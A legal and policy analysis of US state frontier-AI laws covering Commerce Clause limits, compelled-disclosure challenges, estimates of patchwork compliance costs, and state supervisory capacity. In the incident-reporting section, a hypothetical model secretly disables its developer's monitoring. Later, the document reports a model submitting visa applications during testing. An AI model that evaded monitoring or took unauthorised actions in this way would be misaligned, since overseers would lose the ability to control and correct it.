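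California, New York and Illinois apply the same frontier safety duties to local and out-of-state companies, so a claim that their laws discriminate against out-of-state companies would probably fail. The claim would be much stronger against a state that exempted companies with a local data center. States have more freedom to favor local institutions when they spend their own money, which is why New York can reserve Empire AI for its own.

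### Burdens on interstate trade

A court can still strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a case about an Arizona order that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there. The court also considers whether the state could have achieved its aim with less effect on other states.

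Challengers rarely win under *Pike*, and many of their victories have involved transport. Iowa once banned 65-foot trucks that neighboring states allowed, so trucking companies had to drive around Iowa or move their loads onto smaller trucks. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1981 after finding that its safety benefit was illusory. Paul Mezzina, an appellate lawyer interviewed in *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained* from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that courts look for red flags such as very disruptive burdens or far-fetched benefits.

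### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2023. California's voters had approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork in the state if the breeding pig lacked room to lie down, stand up, stretch its limbs or turn around. The ban applies wherever the farm is, and California imports almost all its pork, so most of the initial cost would fall on farmers elsewhere. Two farm groups sued, estimating that compliance would raise farmers' costs by 9.2%. They conceded that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state farmers, because Californian farmers had to meet the same standard.

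The farm groups first asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere. All nine justices rejected it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that many state laws, perhaps most, influence behavior in other states. For example, income taxes lead people to move, and environmental laws affect where companies build factories.

The groups also argued that Proposition 12 failed the *Pike* test, and the justices split on that argument. FindLaw reproduces their five opinions, which divide as follows.

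| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Can a court weigh this law's costs against its benefits? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Sotomayor, Kagan | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Did the farm groups plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Should the *Pike* claim continue? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett, Sotomayor, Kagan |

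The groups had a majority on each of the first two questions, but they needed five justices to answer yes to both, and only four did.

When no single explanation has five votes, lower courts normally follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (Goldsmith and Volokh, 2023) argues that the narrowest reasoning here is the four-justice view that the groups had not alleged a substantial burden. Those justices said that farmers could give all their pigs more space, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. They also said that the Constitution does not protect a company's preferred way of doing business. Mezzina points out that following this view is awkward for lower-court judges, because five justices disagreed with its reasoning.

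The Congressional Research Service concludes that future challengers will have to allege discrimination before a court will weigh a state law's burdens against its benefits. That seems too strong. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, wrote that the failure to allege discrimination did not defeat the farm groups' claim, and the four partial dissenters agreed.

*Ross* might protect an AI safety law less than it protected Proposition 12, the pork law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the burden was substantial, but she voted to uphold the law because a court cannot weigh a moral objection to cruelty against economic costs. A safety law's benefits are the deaths and damage it prevents, which governments routinely compare with costs. If Barrett accepted that comparison, she and the four partial dissenters would form a majority for letting a challenge proceed.

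The state could still win at the next stage, because courts usually defer to states on safety. But it might have trouble showing how much its law reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. A challenger would call the benefit speculative, and the state would reply that it doesn't have to wait for a disaster before regulating.

### Conduct wholly outside the state

Under *Ross*, a state's reach still has limits. The farm groups had relied on *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which four justices objected to an Illinois corporate takeover law that directly regulated share sales outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. In a footnote, the *Ross* majority distinguished that law from Proposition 12, which covers only pork that companies choose to sell in California. The majority added that *Edgar* might have been about "the territorial limits of state authority"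 rather than the Commerce Clause.

A commentary on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy interprets the footnote as an admission that some part of the Constitution must still confine states to their own territory. That part may be the Due Process Clause. William Jay, another lawyer on the a16z panel, gives the example of an Idaho law that fines a Virginian for drinking a pint in England. Idaho has no connection with the trip, so the fine would be unconstitutional even if the Commerce Clause did not forbid it.

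Lower courts still strike down some state laws for reaching too far. Minnesota tried to regulate the prices drug manufacturers charged wholesalers, even for sales in other states. A federal appeals court invalidated the attempt in 2025, according to *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo by the law firm Arnold & Porter for the American Innovators Network, an industry group. The court held that a law controlling the price of sales wholly outside the state is invalid even if the law does not discriminate. It is uncertain whether the same reasoning covers laws unrelated to prices.

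### A model trained in Texas and offered in New York

Suppose a California company called Birch trains a model in Texas and offers it to New Yorkers online. New York is considering making Birch publish a safety framework, change how it trains the model, or keep the model off the market. The likely result depends heavily on whether New York regulates the offer to New Yorkers or Birch's conduct everywhere. The table covers only the limits on a state's reach and leaves aside free speech.

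| New York's duty | If it applies only to models offered to New Yorkers | If it applies to Birch's conduct anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Probably valid | Doubtful if Birch has no New York users |
| Change the training | Uncertain, with a serious *Pike* claim | Probably invalid |
| Do not release the model | Probably valid if Birch can block New York users | Almost certainly invalid |

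The framework is the easiest case. If it cost Birch $2 million a year and Birch had $1 billion in annual revenue, the burden would be 0.2% of revenue, and Birch could use the same document in every state. Jay still objects to laws that bar a company from deploying a model anywhere until it has filed paperwork with one state. Even if the paperwork were cheap, Birch would need New York's permission to sell in Ohio.

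A court might avoid this problem by reading the law narrowly. Allon Kedem, a lawyer on the panel, notes that legislatures often write duties in general terms, and that courts may interpret those duties as covering only products sold or used in the state. California's SB 53 has no such explicit limit, so its reach may depend on whether courts infer one.

A duty to change training might, for example, require developers to leave certain papers on dangerous viruses out of their training data. New York could forbid anyone to *offer New Yorkers* a model trained on those papers, or it could forbid anyone to *train* a model on them if New Yorkers later use it. Mezzina draws the same distinction for pork: California banned certain sales in California, but a ban on raising the pigs in Iowa would have posed more serious questions.

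The difference between the two versions matters more when a company stays out of New York, since both might have the same effect on a company that wants to sell there. Under the first version, Birch can train as it likes and sell in the other 49 states. Under the second, Birch's work in Texas could break New York law if a customer later took the model to Albany.

A ban on offering the model to New Yorkers would be drastic but easier to defend than it sounds. Gorsuch noted that many states ban the sale of horsemeat and some ban fireworks or plastic grocery bags. A ban on releasing the model anywhere would be very different, because New York would prohibit transactions between a Californian seller and an Ohioan buyer.

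### Can one model differ by state?

Goldsmith and Volokh argue that a state's power over online services should depend partly on whether companies can tell where their users are. In 1997, a federal court struck down a New York ban on sending minors certain sexual material online, reasoning that nobody could keep internet content out of a single state. Companies now routinely locate their users for advertising, fraud detection and legal compliance. In 2014, an appeals court rejected a Commerce Clause objection to applying California's captioning rules to CNN's website, because CNN could offer captions to Californians alone.

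Birch could likewise block New Yorkers, show them a notice or switch off a feature for them. It could also fine-tune a separate version for New York, though it would then have to test and maintain both. It could not realistically repeat its main training run for a state with about 6% of the country's people. Some safety duties cannot be met for one state alone. For example, the same weights serve users in every state, so Birch cannot protect them from theft only for New York.

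This weakens the comparison with most websites, but does not necessarily invalidate a state law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in his partial dissent in *Ross* that farmers could not practically separate pigs bound for California, and many could not afford to give up 13% of the national pork market. The Court still rejected the challenge to the law. Under the four-justice reasoning, Birch's ability to leave New York could be enough for a state law to stand, even if leaving would be costly.

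A developer that publishes its weights cannot withdraw from New York, because it cannot keep out copies of a model that anyone can download. A rule for every model used in New York would therefore in effect apply to every open model in the country. Arnold & Porter considers laws that a company cannot avoid by leaving the state among the best candidates for a *Pike* challenge. But the memo treats the outcome for free, open models as uncertain, because a court might see giving a model away as just one way of doing business.

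New York could reduce the risk by excusing developers that make reasonable efforts to keep noncompliant models out of the state. Goldsmith and Volokh's defense of state internet laws depends on such an excuse. The excuse would also protect Birch from liability if a New Yorker disguised their location.

### Should development be left to Congress?

Many opponents of state frontier laws accept that states can regulate how people use AI. a16z argues that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. Otherwise, one large state could set training rules for everyone through the California effect. Kavanaugh warned in *Ross* that states could exclude fruit picked by immigrants without legal status, or goods made by workers paid less than $20 an hour. By the same reasoning, a state could exclude AI models because of the political views in their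 training data.

Frazier (2026), in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, tries to turn this concern into a constitutional rule. Under the proposed doctrine, a state law is invalid if it does any of the following:

- eliminates access to a national market
- fragments a subject that needs one national rule
- hinders an established federal initiative.

Frazier draws these tests from *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Washington State had refused to let a man run buses between Seattle and Portland because it thought the route already had enough transport. The Supreme Court ruled against the state, finding that its permit rule was mainly meant to prevent competition, not to protect the roads.

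The second test matters most for AI. Frazier relies on *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), which struck down Arizona's limits of 14 cars on passenger trains and 70 on freight trains. Freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125 cars, so railroads had to break up trains before they entered Arizona and reassemble them after they left. The Court held that any limit on train length had to be national. Frazier argues that New York's RAISE Act is likewise unconstitutional because developers cannot train models to satisfy New York, California and every other state at once.

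The comparison with trains is weak for now, because a railroad crossing the Southwest could not easily avoid Arizona, whereas most developers can block users in New York. The frontier laws are also similar to one another, and mostly require developers to publish and report information. The *Ross* majority, which noted that "pigs are not trucks or trains," said that the Commerce Clause displaces a whole field of state law only rarely, when a lack of uniformity would impede the flow of goods between states.

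The main disagreement between Frazier and the Court is over what to infer from Congress's silence. Frazier treats silence as a possible sign that the Constitution reserves the subject for a single national authority. In *Ross*, the majority noted that pork producers had repeatedly failed to persuade Congress to act, and was unwilling to give them in court what they had not won from Congress. Gorsuch, writing partly for a smaller group of justices, also answered the complaint about California's size, arguing that if a large market made a state's rules invalid, voters in small states would have more power over what their shops sell than voters in large ones.

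Frazier's argument would be much stronger if state laws conflicted. Suppose New York banned models trained on the virus papers, while Texas banned models whose developers had removed lawful scientific work. Birch would have to train two models or withdraw from one state. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Ross* how courts should treat such conflicts. Goldsmith and Volokh doubt that inconsistency alone makes a law invalid, but a court could still count it as part of the burden under *Pike*. No court has yet adopted Frazier's proposal as a separate doctrine, and Frazier acknowledges that only a handful of cases support each test.

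New York could also reply that a carelessly trained model can kill New Yorkers even if its developer works elsewhere. The Supreme Court has long accepted that a state may punish an out-of-state act that was intended to cause harm within the state and did. But Birch does not intend a catastrophe, and so far there is only a risk of harm. The argument also has no obvious limit, because it would let every state claim authority over every developer in the world, including those that sell nothing in that state.

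The harm argument is stronger when the company also sells in the state. If Birch offers New Yorkers a model, New York can cite both the transaction and the danger. The argument is also stronger in a lawsuit after an accident, when a New York court has an injured New Yorker before it and does not have to guess whether the training in Texas had effects in New York.

### Can a state make companies publish information about their models?

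The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. California is defending its law AB 2013 against the objection that it forces developers to speak. The law requires them to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists what the summary must cover, including who owns or supplied the data, how many data points there are, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal information. The law has no exemption for small companies or free products.

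xAI sued California's attorney general shortly before the law took effect in January 2026. Its main claim is that the state is compelling it to speak. It also argues that the law is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation, since even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law asks only for general descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

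The free speech claim depends largely on how closely the court examines the law. There are three main candidates:

- *Strict scrutiny*, which xAI wants, would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Few laws pass.
- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to many rules on commercial speech. The state needs a substantial interest and a law that directly advances it without restricting or requiring much more speech than necessary.
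- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, is the easiest to meet. It covers factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service, which a state can require if the duty is reasonably related to its interest and not too burdensome. *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a brief filed in support of California, asks the appeals court to use this test.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes his reasoning that the summaries help people decide whether to use xAI's model or a competitor's. But LawAI reports that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win.

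xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so Bernal's decision was still the latest ruling and companies still had to publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and even a win for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

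Some free speech advocates do not side with xAI. In a brief supporting greater transparency, the Knight Institute argues that large companies control what the public can learn about AI systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). People who do not know how a company built its model are poorly placed to question the model's output.

No court appears to have ruled on the three frontier safety laws by early December 2026. One reason they may be harder to defend than AB 2013 is that a company's assessment of catastrophic risk, unlike the number of data points in a training set, includes judgments on which experts disagree. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, because the requirement forced them to take positions on controversial subjects.

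A November 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling on climate disclosures suggests something similar. The court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If judges accept required disclosure of measured facts more readily than forecasts, a developer's published risk assessment will be more vulnerable to legal challenge than a statement of its model's intended uses. Confidential incident reports should be safer than either, since companies routinely have to report accidents to regulators.

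The safety laws also have some advantages. Preventing mass deaths is a stronger reason for disclosure than helping customers compare chatbots, and the laws let a company write its framework in its own words. A Ninth Circuit decision against AB 2013 would make California's SB 53 easier to challenge, but it would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits.

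## How much does a patchwork of state rules cost?

Companies that want Congress to preempt state AI laws often argue that complying with many different sets of rules costs too much. Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's AI Moratorium*, a statement from a group that campaigns for lower taxes, goes further and calls it "impossible" for deployers to comply with 50 state laws. The word "patchwork" covers four different problems:

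- *Many bills.* Companies have to track them and may lobby against them, though most never pass.
- *Duplicate duties.* Several states require the same thing, such as a report on the same incident.
- *Differing duties that one policy can satisfy.* Florida and Washington State prescribe different warning sentences for certain political ads made with AI, but a national ad can carry both.
- *Contradictory duties.* A company cannot obey one state without breaking another's law.

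State laws truly conflict only when they impose contradictory duties. Other duties still cost companies money, but the right measure of a patchwork's cost is what companies spend to comply with every state's law, minus what they would spend to comply with one equally strict national law. Without that subtraction, an estimate includes costs that a national law would also impose.

### How many state AI laws are there?

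Counts of state AI legislation differ in what they include. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* includes every bill related to AI. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives a New York University center's count of enacted AI laws, with data-center laws kept separate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and leaves out subjects such as elections and criminal law. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, relies on a list that the National Conference of State Legislatures last updated on 10 July 2025. Figures for 2026 are still partial, including the March count in MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026*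 (2026).

| Period | Counted by | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | MultiState | 1,208 | 144 |
| 2025 | Brennen | Not given | 159 |
| 2025 | Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20, including some awaiting a governor's signature |
| 2025, to 10 July | CCIA | 1,134 | 131 |
| 2026, to March | MultiState | 1,561 | Not given |
| 2026, to 1 July | Brennen | Not given | 109 |

The number of bills is a poor guide to the number of laws. By March 2026, legislators had introduced more AI bills than in all of 2025, but by 1 July they had enacted 109 AI laws, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier. Twenty-nine states had enacted at least one, down from 39.

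Few of these laws are about frontier models. Of the 144 laws that MultiState counted for 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 applied only to government, and 27 imposed no requirements. Only 28 put specific duties on private developers or deployers, and two, California's and New York's, dealt with frontier safety. CCIA's count excludes both because their governors signed them after July. In 2026, Illinois added a third frontier safety law, and Connecticut adopted whistleblower protections for frontier developers' employees but not the other duties in those laws. Frontier developers must also follow some of the other laws, such as those on chatbots.

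### Do any state AI laws truly conflict?

CCIA warns that state AI laws will contradict each other, but it doesn't name two that do. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, also refer to conflicting laws without naming a pair.

Laws that look opposed may be compatible. Under a 2025 Texas law, a disparate impact is not enough on its own to prove that a company intended its AI to discriminate. Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent such an impact. Texas did not forbid companies to take that care, so a company that followed Colorado's rule everywhere would have obeyed both laws.

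Companies can sometimes obey even contradictory rules by treating users in each state differently. Suppose one state required chatbots to check users' identity documents and another banned collecting them. A company could obey both laws by checking documents only in the first state, but it would have to pay for two systems.

Two states' laws can truly conflict only if both regulate something a company cannot vary by state, such as a training run. The three frontier laws avoid such conflicts because they don't prescribe how to train a model. The clearest allegation of conflict so far involved a state and the federal government. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's 2024 act compelled discrimination that the Constitution forbids.

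### Reporting one incident to three states

Alder, the invented company from earlier, sells access to a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois. In this example, its model secretly disables the company's monitoring outside any test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. By 9 a.m. on Monday, Alder's engineers have enough evidence to reasonably believe this has happened, and by Wednesday evening they are certain.

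Alder must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday. California's 15-day deadline runs from when Alder discovers the incident, and the discovery date could be Monday or Wednesday. Alder can avoid that question by reporting to all three states by Thursday morning, because a report that meets the 72-hour deadline also meets the 15-day one.

Alder can also use nearly the same text in its incident reports. The New York State Senate's copy of the amended RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does, and the two states ask for the same details. But Alder must still file with one office in California, one in New York and two in Illinois, and neither California nor New York accepts a report to another state in place of its own.

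Suppose the first report takes 60 hours at $250 an hour, and adapting it for each of the other three offices takes four hours. The first report then costs $15,000, and the other three add $3,000. Officials in each state might also ask their own follow-up questions, and each state could impose a separate penalty for missing its deadline. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running their programs.

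Different definitions would cause more trouble. Under New York's original bill, Alder would probably have had to report stolen weights sooner there than in California. It could still have followed a simple policy of reporting every theft to both states, but it would then have told California more than its law required.

Lawyers disagree about what to call this arrangement. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois's law as adding to a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from the audit, which is a new duty.

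### CCIA's $600 billion

In November 2025, while Congress was considering adding preemption of state AI laws to a defense bill, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

About $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue. CCIA calculates it in three steps:

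1. It takes a projection that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035, from Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, published by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.
2. It assumes that the gain grows evenly, from 0.15% of output in 2026 to 1.5% in 2035. The extra output over the ten years adds up to $3,244 billion.
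3. It multiplies this by 17.3%, the average share of output that the federal government collects. $3,244 billion × 0.173 = $561 billion.

The other $39 billion comes from cheaper federal contracts. CCIA assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that preemption raises AI use among professional-services contractors by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts.

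The main problem is that the first step treats the whole difference between Arnon's two economies, one with AI and one without, as the effect of preemption. This in effect assumes that AI would add nothing to output before 2036 if state laws stayed in force. CCIA argues that state laws would delay most of AI's benefits beyond the ten-year period, but it does not measure how much they slow adoption, and its calculation counts all of the benefits rather than most.

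The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) expects AI to raise productivity even without preemption, since its forecasts assume current law, which lets states regulate AI. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts the boost at 0.1 percentage points for 2026 to 2036. Arnon gives a very preliminary estimate that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over ten years. CCIA's estimate of the savings from preemption alone, over the same ten years, is 50% larger.

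The table shows how the total changes with the share of AI's gains that depends on preemption. The third row uses one-fifth to match the 20% in CCIA's contracts calculation.

| Assumption | Extra tax revenue | Cheaper contracts | Total saving over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA's assumptions | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
| Both effects are half as large | $280 billion | $20 billion | $300 billion |
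| A fifth of AI's effect on output depends on preemption | $112 billion | $39 billion | $151 billion |
| Both effects are 2% and 10% of CCIA's, respectively | $11 billion | $4 billion | $15 billion |

The calculation is simple multiplication, so halving the assumed effects halves the total. CCIA's evidence doesn't show which row is closest to the truth.

CCIA's figures have also changed a lot. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025), by the same economist, put the benefit at up to $269 billion. The later estimate projected smaller savings on contracts but nearly three times as much extra tax revenue. The difference came from new assumptions about AI's effect on the economy, not from new evidence about state laws.

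State laws could still slow adoption. A vendor may delay a product while lawyers check it against each state's rules, and insurers may charge more to cover an uncertain risk. Even $15 billion over ten years would be worth saving if the laws did no good. But CCIA's estimate omits the harm that state laws prevent, so even an accurate version would not show that preemption was worthwhile. In December 2026, CCIA (2026) made the more modest claim that inconsistent state rules can raise compliance costs and create legal uncertainty.

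### What do privacy and AI rules cost small firms?

Privacy law is a useful comparison because about 20 states have broad privacy laws and Congress has not passed one. In 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. The foundation tried to isolate the costs that states impose on each other's businesses, but its forecast was for 50 different laws, and many of the laws that states have since passed share a common template.

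In 2019, consultants for California's Department of Justice estimated that complying with the state's first broad privacy law would initially cost about $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. That would be $5,000 per employee at a firm of ten and $2,000 at a firm of a thousand. Rules with high fixed costs hurt small firms more, even when only one state has them.

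Crenshaw and Richards report that newer California rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions will cost small businesses in the state nearly $16,000 a year. They warn that a local coffee shop owner might hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. But few coffee shops would have to comply, because California's privacy law mainly covers companies that have more than about $26 million in annual revenue, handle data on at least 100,000 Californians or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

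A single law for a whole market can be expensive too. Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing company to study the European Union's privacy regulation. After the regulation took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms. The economists estimated that this was equivalent to the effect of a 20% rise in the cost of data. This is better evidence than a forecast, but it measures the cost of privacy regulation rather than the cost of differences between state rules.

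The Chamber's estimates for AI have a similar limitation. They build on a study of Colorado's 2024 act by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank that favors free enterprise. The study projected a loss of 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030. The Chamber modeled what would happen if Colorado's requirements applied nationwide and projected losses of 92,000 to 713,000 jobs, depending on the assumed effect. This estimates the cost of one strict rule applied everywhere, so a federal law with Colorado's requirements would presumably cost as much. Colorado also replaced the act before it took effect, so nobody can check the forecast.

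The Chamber also reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws, and that a third would scale back their use of AI if they faced rules like Colorado's and California's. These answers don't show how much the laws would cost them.

### Copying, exemptions and the strictest rule

Defenders of state laws reply that states copy one another, as New York and Illinois did with California's frontier law. In the first half of 2026, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, and Brennen found that most built on California's and New York's.

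Small firms can save a lot when states copy each other's laws. Suppose a firm with $1 million in revenue sells hiring software in ten states, and complying with the first state's law costs $20,000. If the other nine laws are nearly identical and cost $2,000 each, the total is $38,000. If each has its own definitions and costs $10,000, the total is $110,000. A single national law costing $20,000 would save the firm 1.8% of its revenue in the first case and 9% in the second.

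Copied laws can still diverge. Republican-supported chatbot bills are more likely to include strong age checks and parental controls. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes the compliance landscape as "increasingly fragmented". States also copy mistakes, such as the gap for stolen weights in all three frontier laws.

Size thresholds exempt small firms from most of the duties in frontier AI laws. They help less with rules on how AI is used, since a small landlord or software firm may have duties under Colorado's new act. The claim that a patchwork crushes small firms is therefore weak for frontier safety laws and more plausible for laws on automated decisions.

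Companies can also follow the strictest rule everywhere. Whether this is cheaper depends partly on their size. Suppose Colorado's right to human review costs 60 cents per job applicant, Coloradans make up 2% of a company's applicants, and software that offers reviews only in Colorado costs $30,000 a year. A company with 10,000 applicants would spend $6,000 on offering reviews to everyone, or $30,120 on offering them only in Colorado, so it would follow Colorado's rule nationwide. A company with a million applicants would offer reviews only in Colorado, because that would cost $42,000 instead of $600,000.

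For frontier developers, following the strictest state's rule may be the obvious choice. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states with frontier laws account for roughly 40% of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Critics of the California effect also object that it lets one state set policy for the whole country. Crenshaw and Richards argue that companies operating nationwide already have to follow the rules of the most restrictive states.

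But critics would overstate the total if they added this cost to the full cost of 50 separate compliance programs. For any one duty, a company either follows the strictest rule everywhere or pays to treat states differently, usually whichever is cheaper.

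## Can a state supervise the companies that train frontier models?

A state's rules on frontier models are worthwhile only if someone can tell whether companies follow them. Supervision involves reading companies' reports, testing models, setting standards for auditors, handling classified information about threats and, in the worst case, stopping a release. Lawyers with subpoena power can do some of this work alone, but other parts require engineers with security clearances.

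### Who would do the work?

California, New York and Illinois assigned the supervision of frontier developers mostly to existing agencies. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates the response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Its warning center can take a report about an out-of-control model at any hour, but working out what the model did requires different skills. New York put its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency has nuclear-safety specialists who monitor the state's reactors, so it is used to employing technical staff. New York and Illinois can recover their costs from large developers, while California's program depends on the state budget.

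The nearest federal equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million and estimates that even a limited version of the center needs $26 million a year.

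| Body | What it can see | Rules it can write for developers | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's emergency office and attorney general | Incident reports, risk summaries and evidence from investigations | Narrow | None under SB 53 |
| New York's financial regulator and attorney general | The same | Broad | None under the RAISE Act |
| Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | The same, plus redacted audits | None stated | None under SB 315 |
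| CAISI | Models that companies agree to share | None | None |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified intelligence, and models that companies agree to share | None | None |
| Commerce Department's export-control bureau | License applications and evidence from investigations | Rules on exports | Claimed in June 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony that it subpoenas | Limited | Only for unfair or deceptive practices, by order or through a court |

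### The case for federal capacity

Bullock argues that only the federal government can do the hardest parts of this work. AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, the country may need much heavier regulation than it has now. The federal government would have to carry it out, because national security is its responsibility under the Constitution and it has far more expertise and money than any state. Bullock thinks the Illinois government, even at its best, has a small fraction of the capacity for complex interstate regulation that the federal government has at its worst. Because an agency cannot learn to regulate AI this heavily in a few months, Bullock argues that Congress should start building one now.

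That is true of the federal government as a whole, but much less true of the part that deals with frontier AI. CAISI's $15 million is less than a ten-thousandth of California's yearly general fund, so California could easily pay for an equivalent. It would have a much harder time copying the NSA, the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, or the Commerce Department's decades of experience writing technical rules.

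Capacity is also of little use if officials do not want to use it. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc (2026), *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). A few weeks earlier, Senator Ted Budd had written to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings (Budd (2026), *CAISI Letter*). By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

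Bullock accepts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, but thinks Congress should create the legal powers anyway, so that they exist when an administration wants to use them. This is a good reason to pass a federal law, but a weaker reason to remove the states' supervisors in the meantime, because expertise that takes years to build can be lost in a few months.

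### Reading reports and investigating companies

A state needs few people to read frontier developers' reports because there are so few developers. If 12 large developers each sent a state four risk summaries a year, five analysts could divide up the 48 summaries and spend about five weeks on each. At $250,000 per analyst, including overhead, the work would cost $1.25 million a year, or about $104,000 per developer. The harder part would be hiring analysts who know enough about the models to notice what a company has left out.

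New York's financial regulator has done similar work. Since 2017, it has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and it has fined companies for weak security. It finalized the rule about six months after proposing it. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later federal officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The federal task was harder because the law covers many more industries, but the delay is a reason to doubt that federal agencies will always write technical rules better or faster than a state.

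The federal government is still designing a reporting system for AI. President Trump's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force after the administration's preferred term for AI, adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February, to decide how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but they discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

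The task force can at least look into any incident it chooses. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force's first action followed a case in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The three state laws would probably not require a company to report such a case if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived the company.

State attorneys general have long experience of investigating technology companies. Texas, with help from outside law firms, sued Meta in 2022 over its use of face recognition and settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. In 2023, more than 40 attorneys general sued Meta over harm to young users. These cases show that states can obtain internal documents from a very large company and pay specialists to interpret them. Lawsuits are good at punishing past conduct, but they can come years after that conduct begins.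 Texas sued 11 years after Facebook introduced the face recognition feature, and officials might have only days to deal with a dangerous model.

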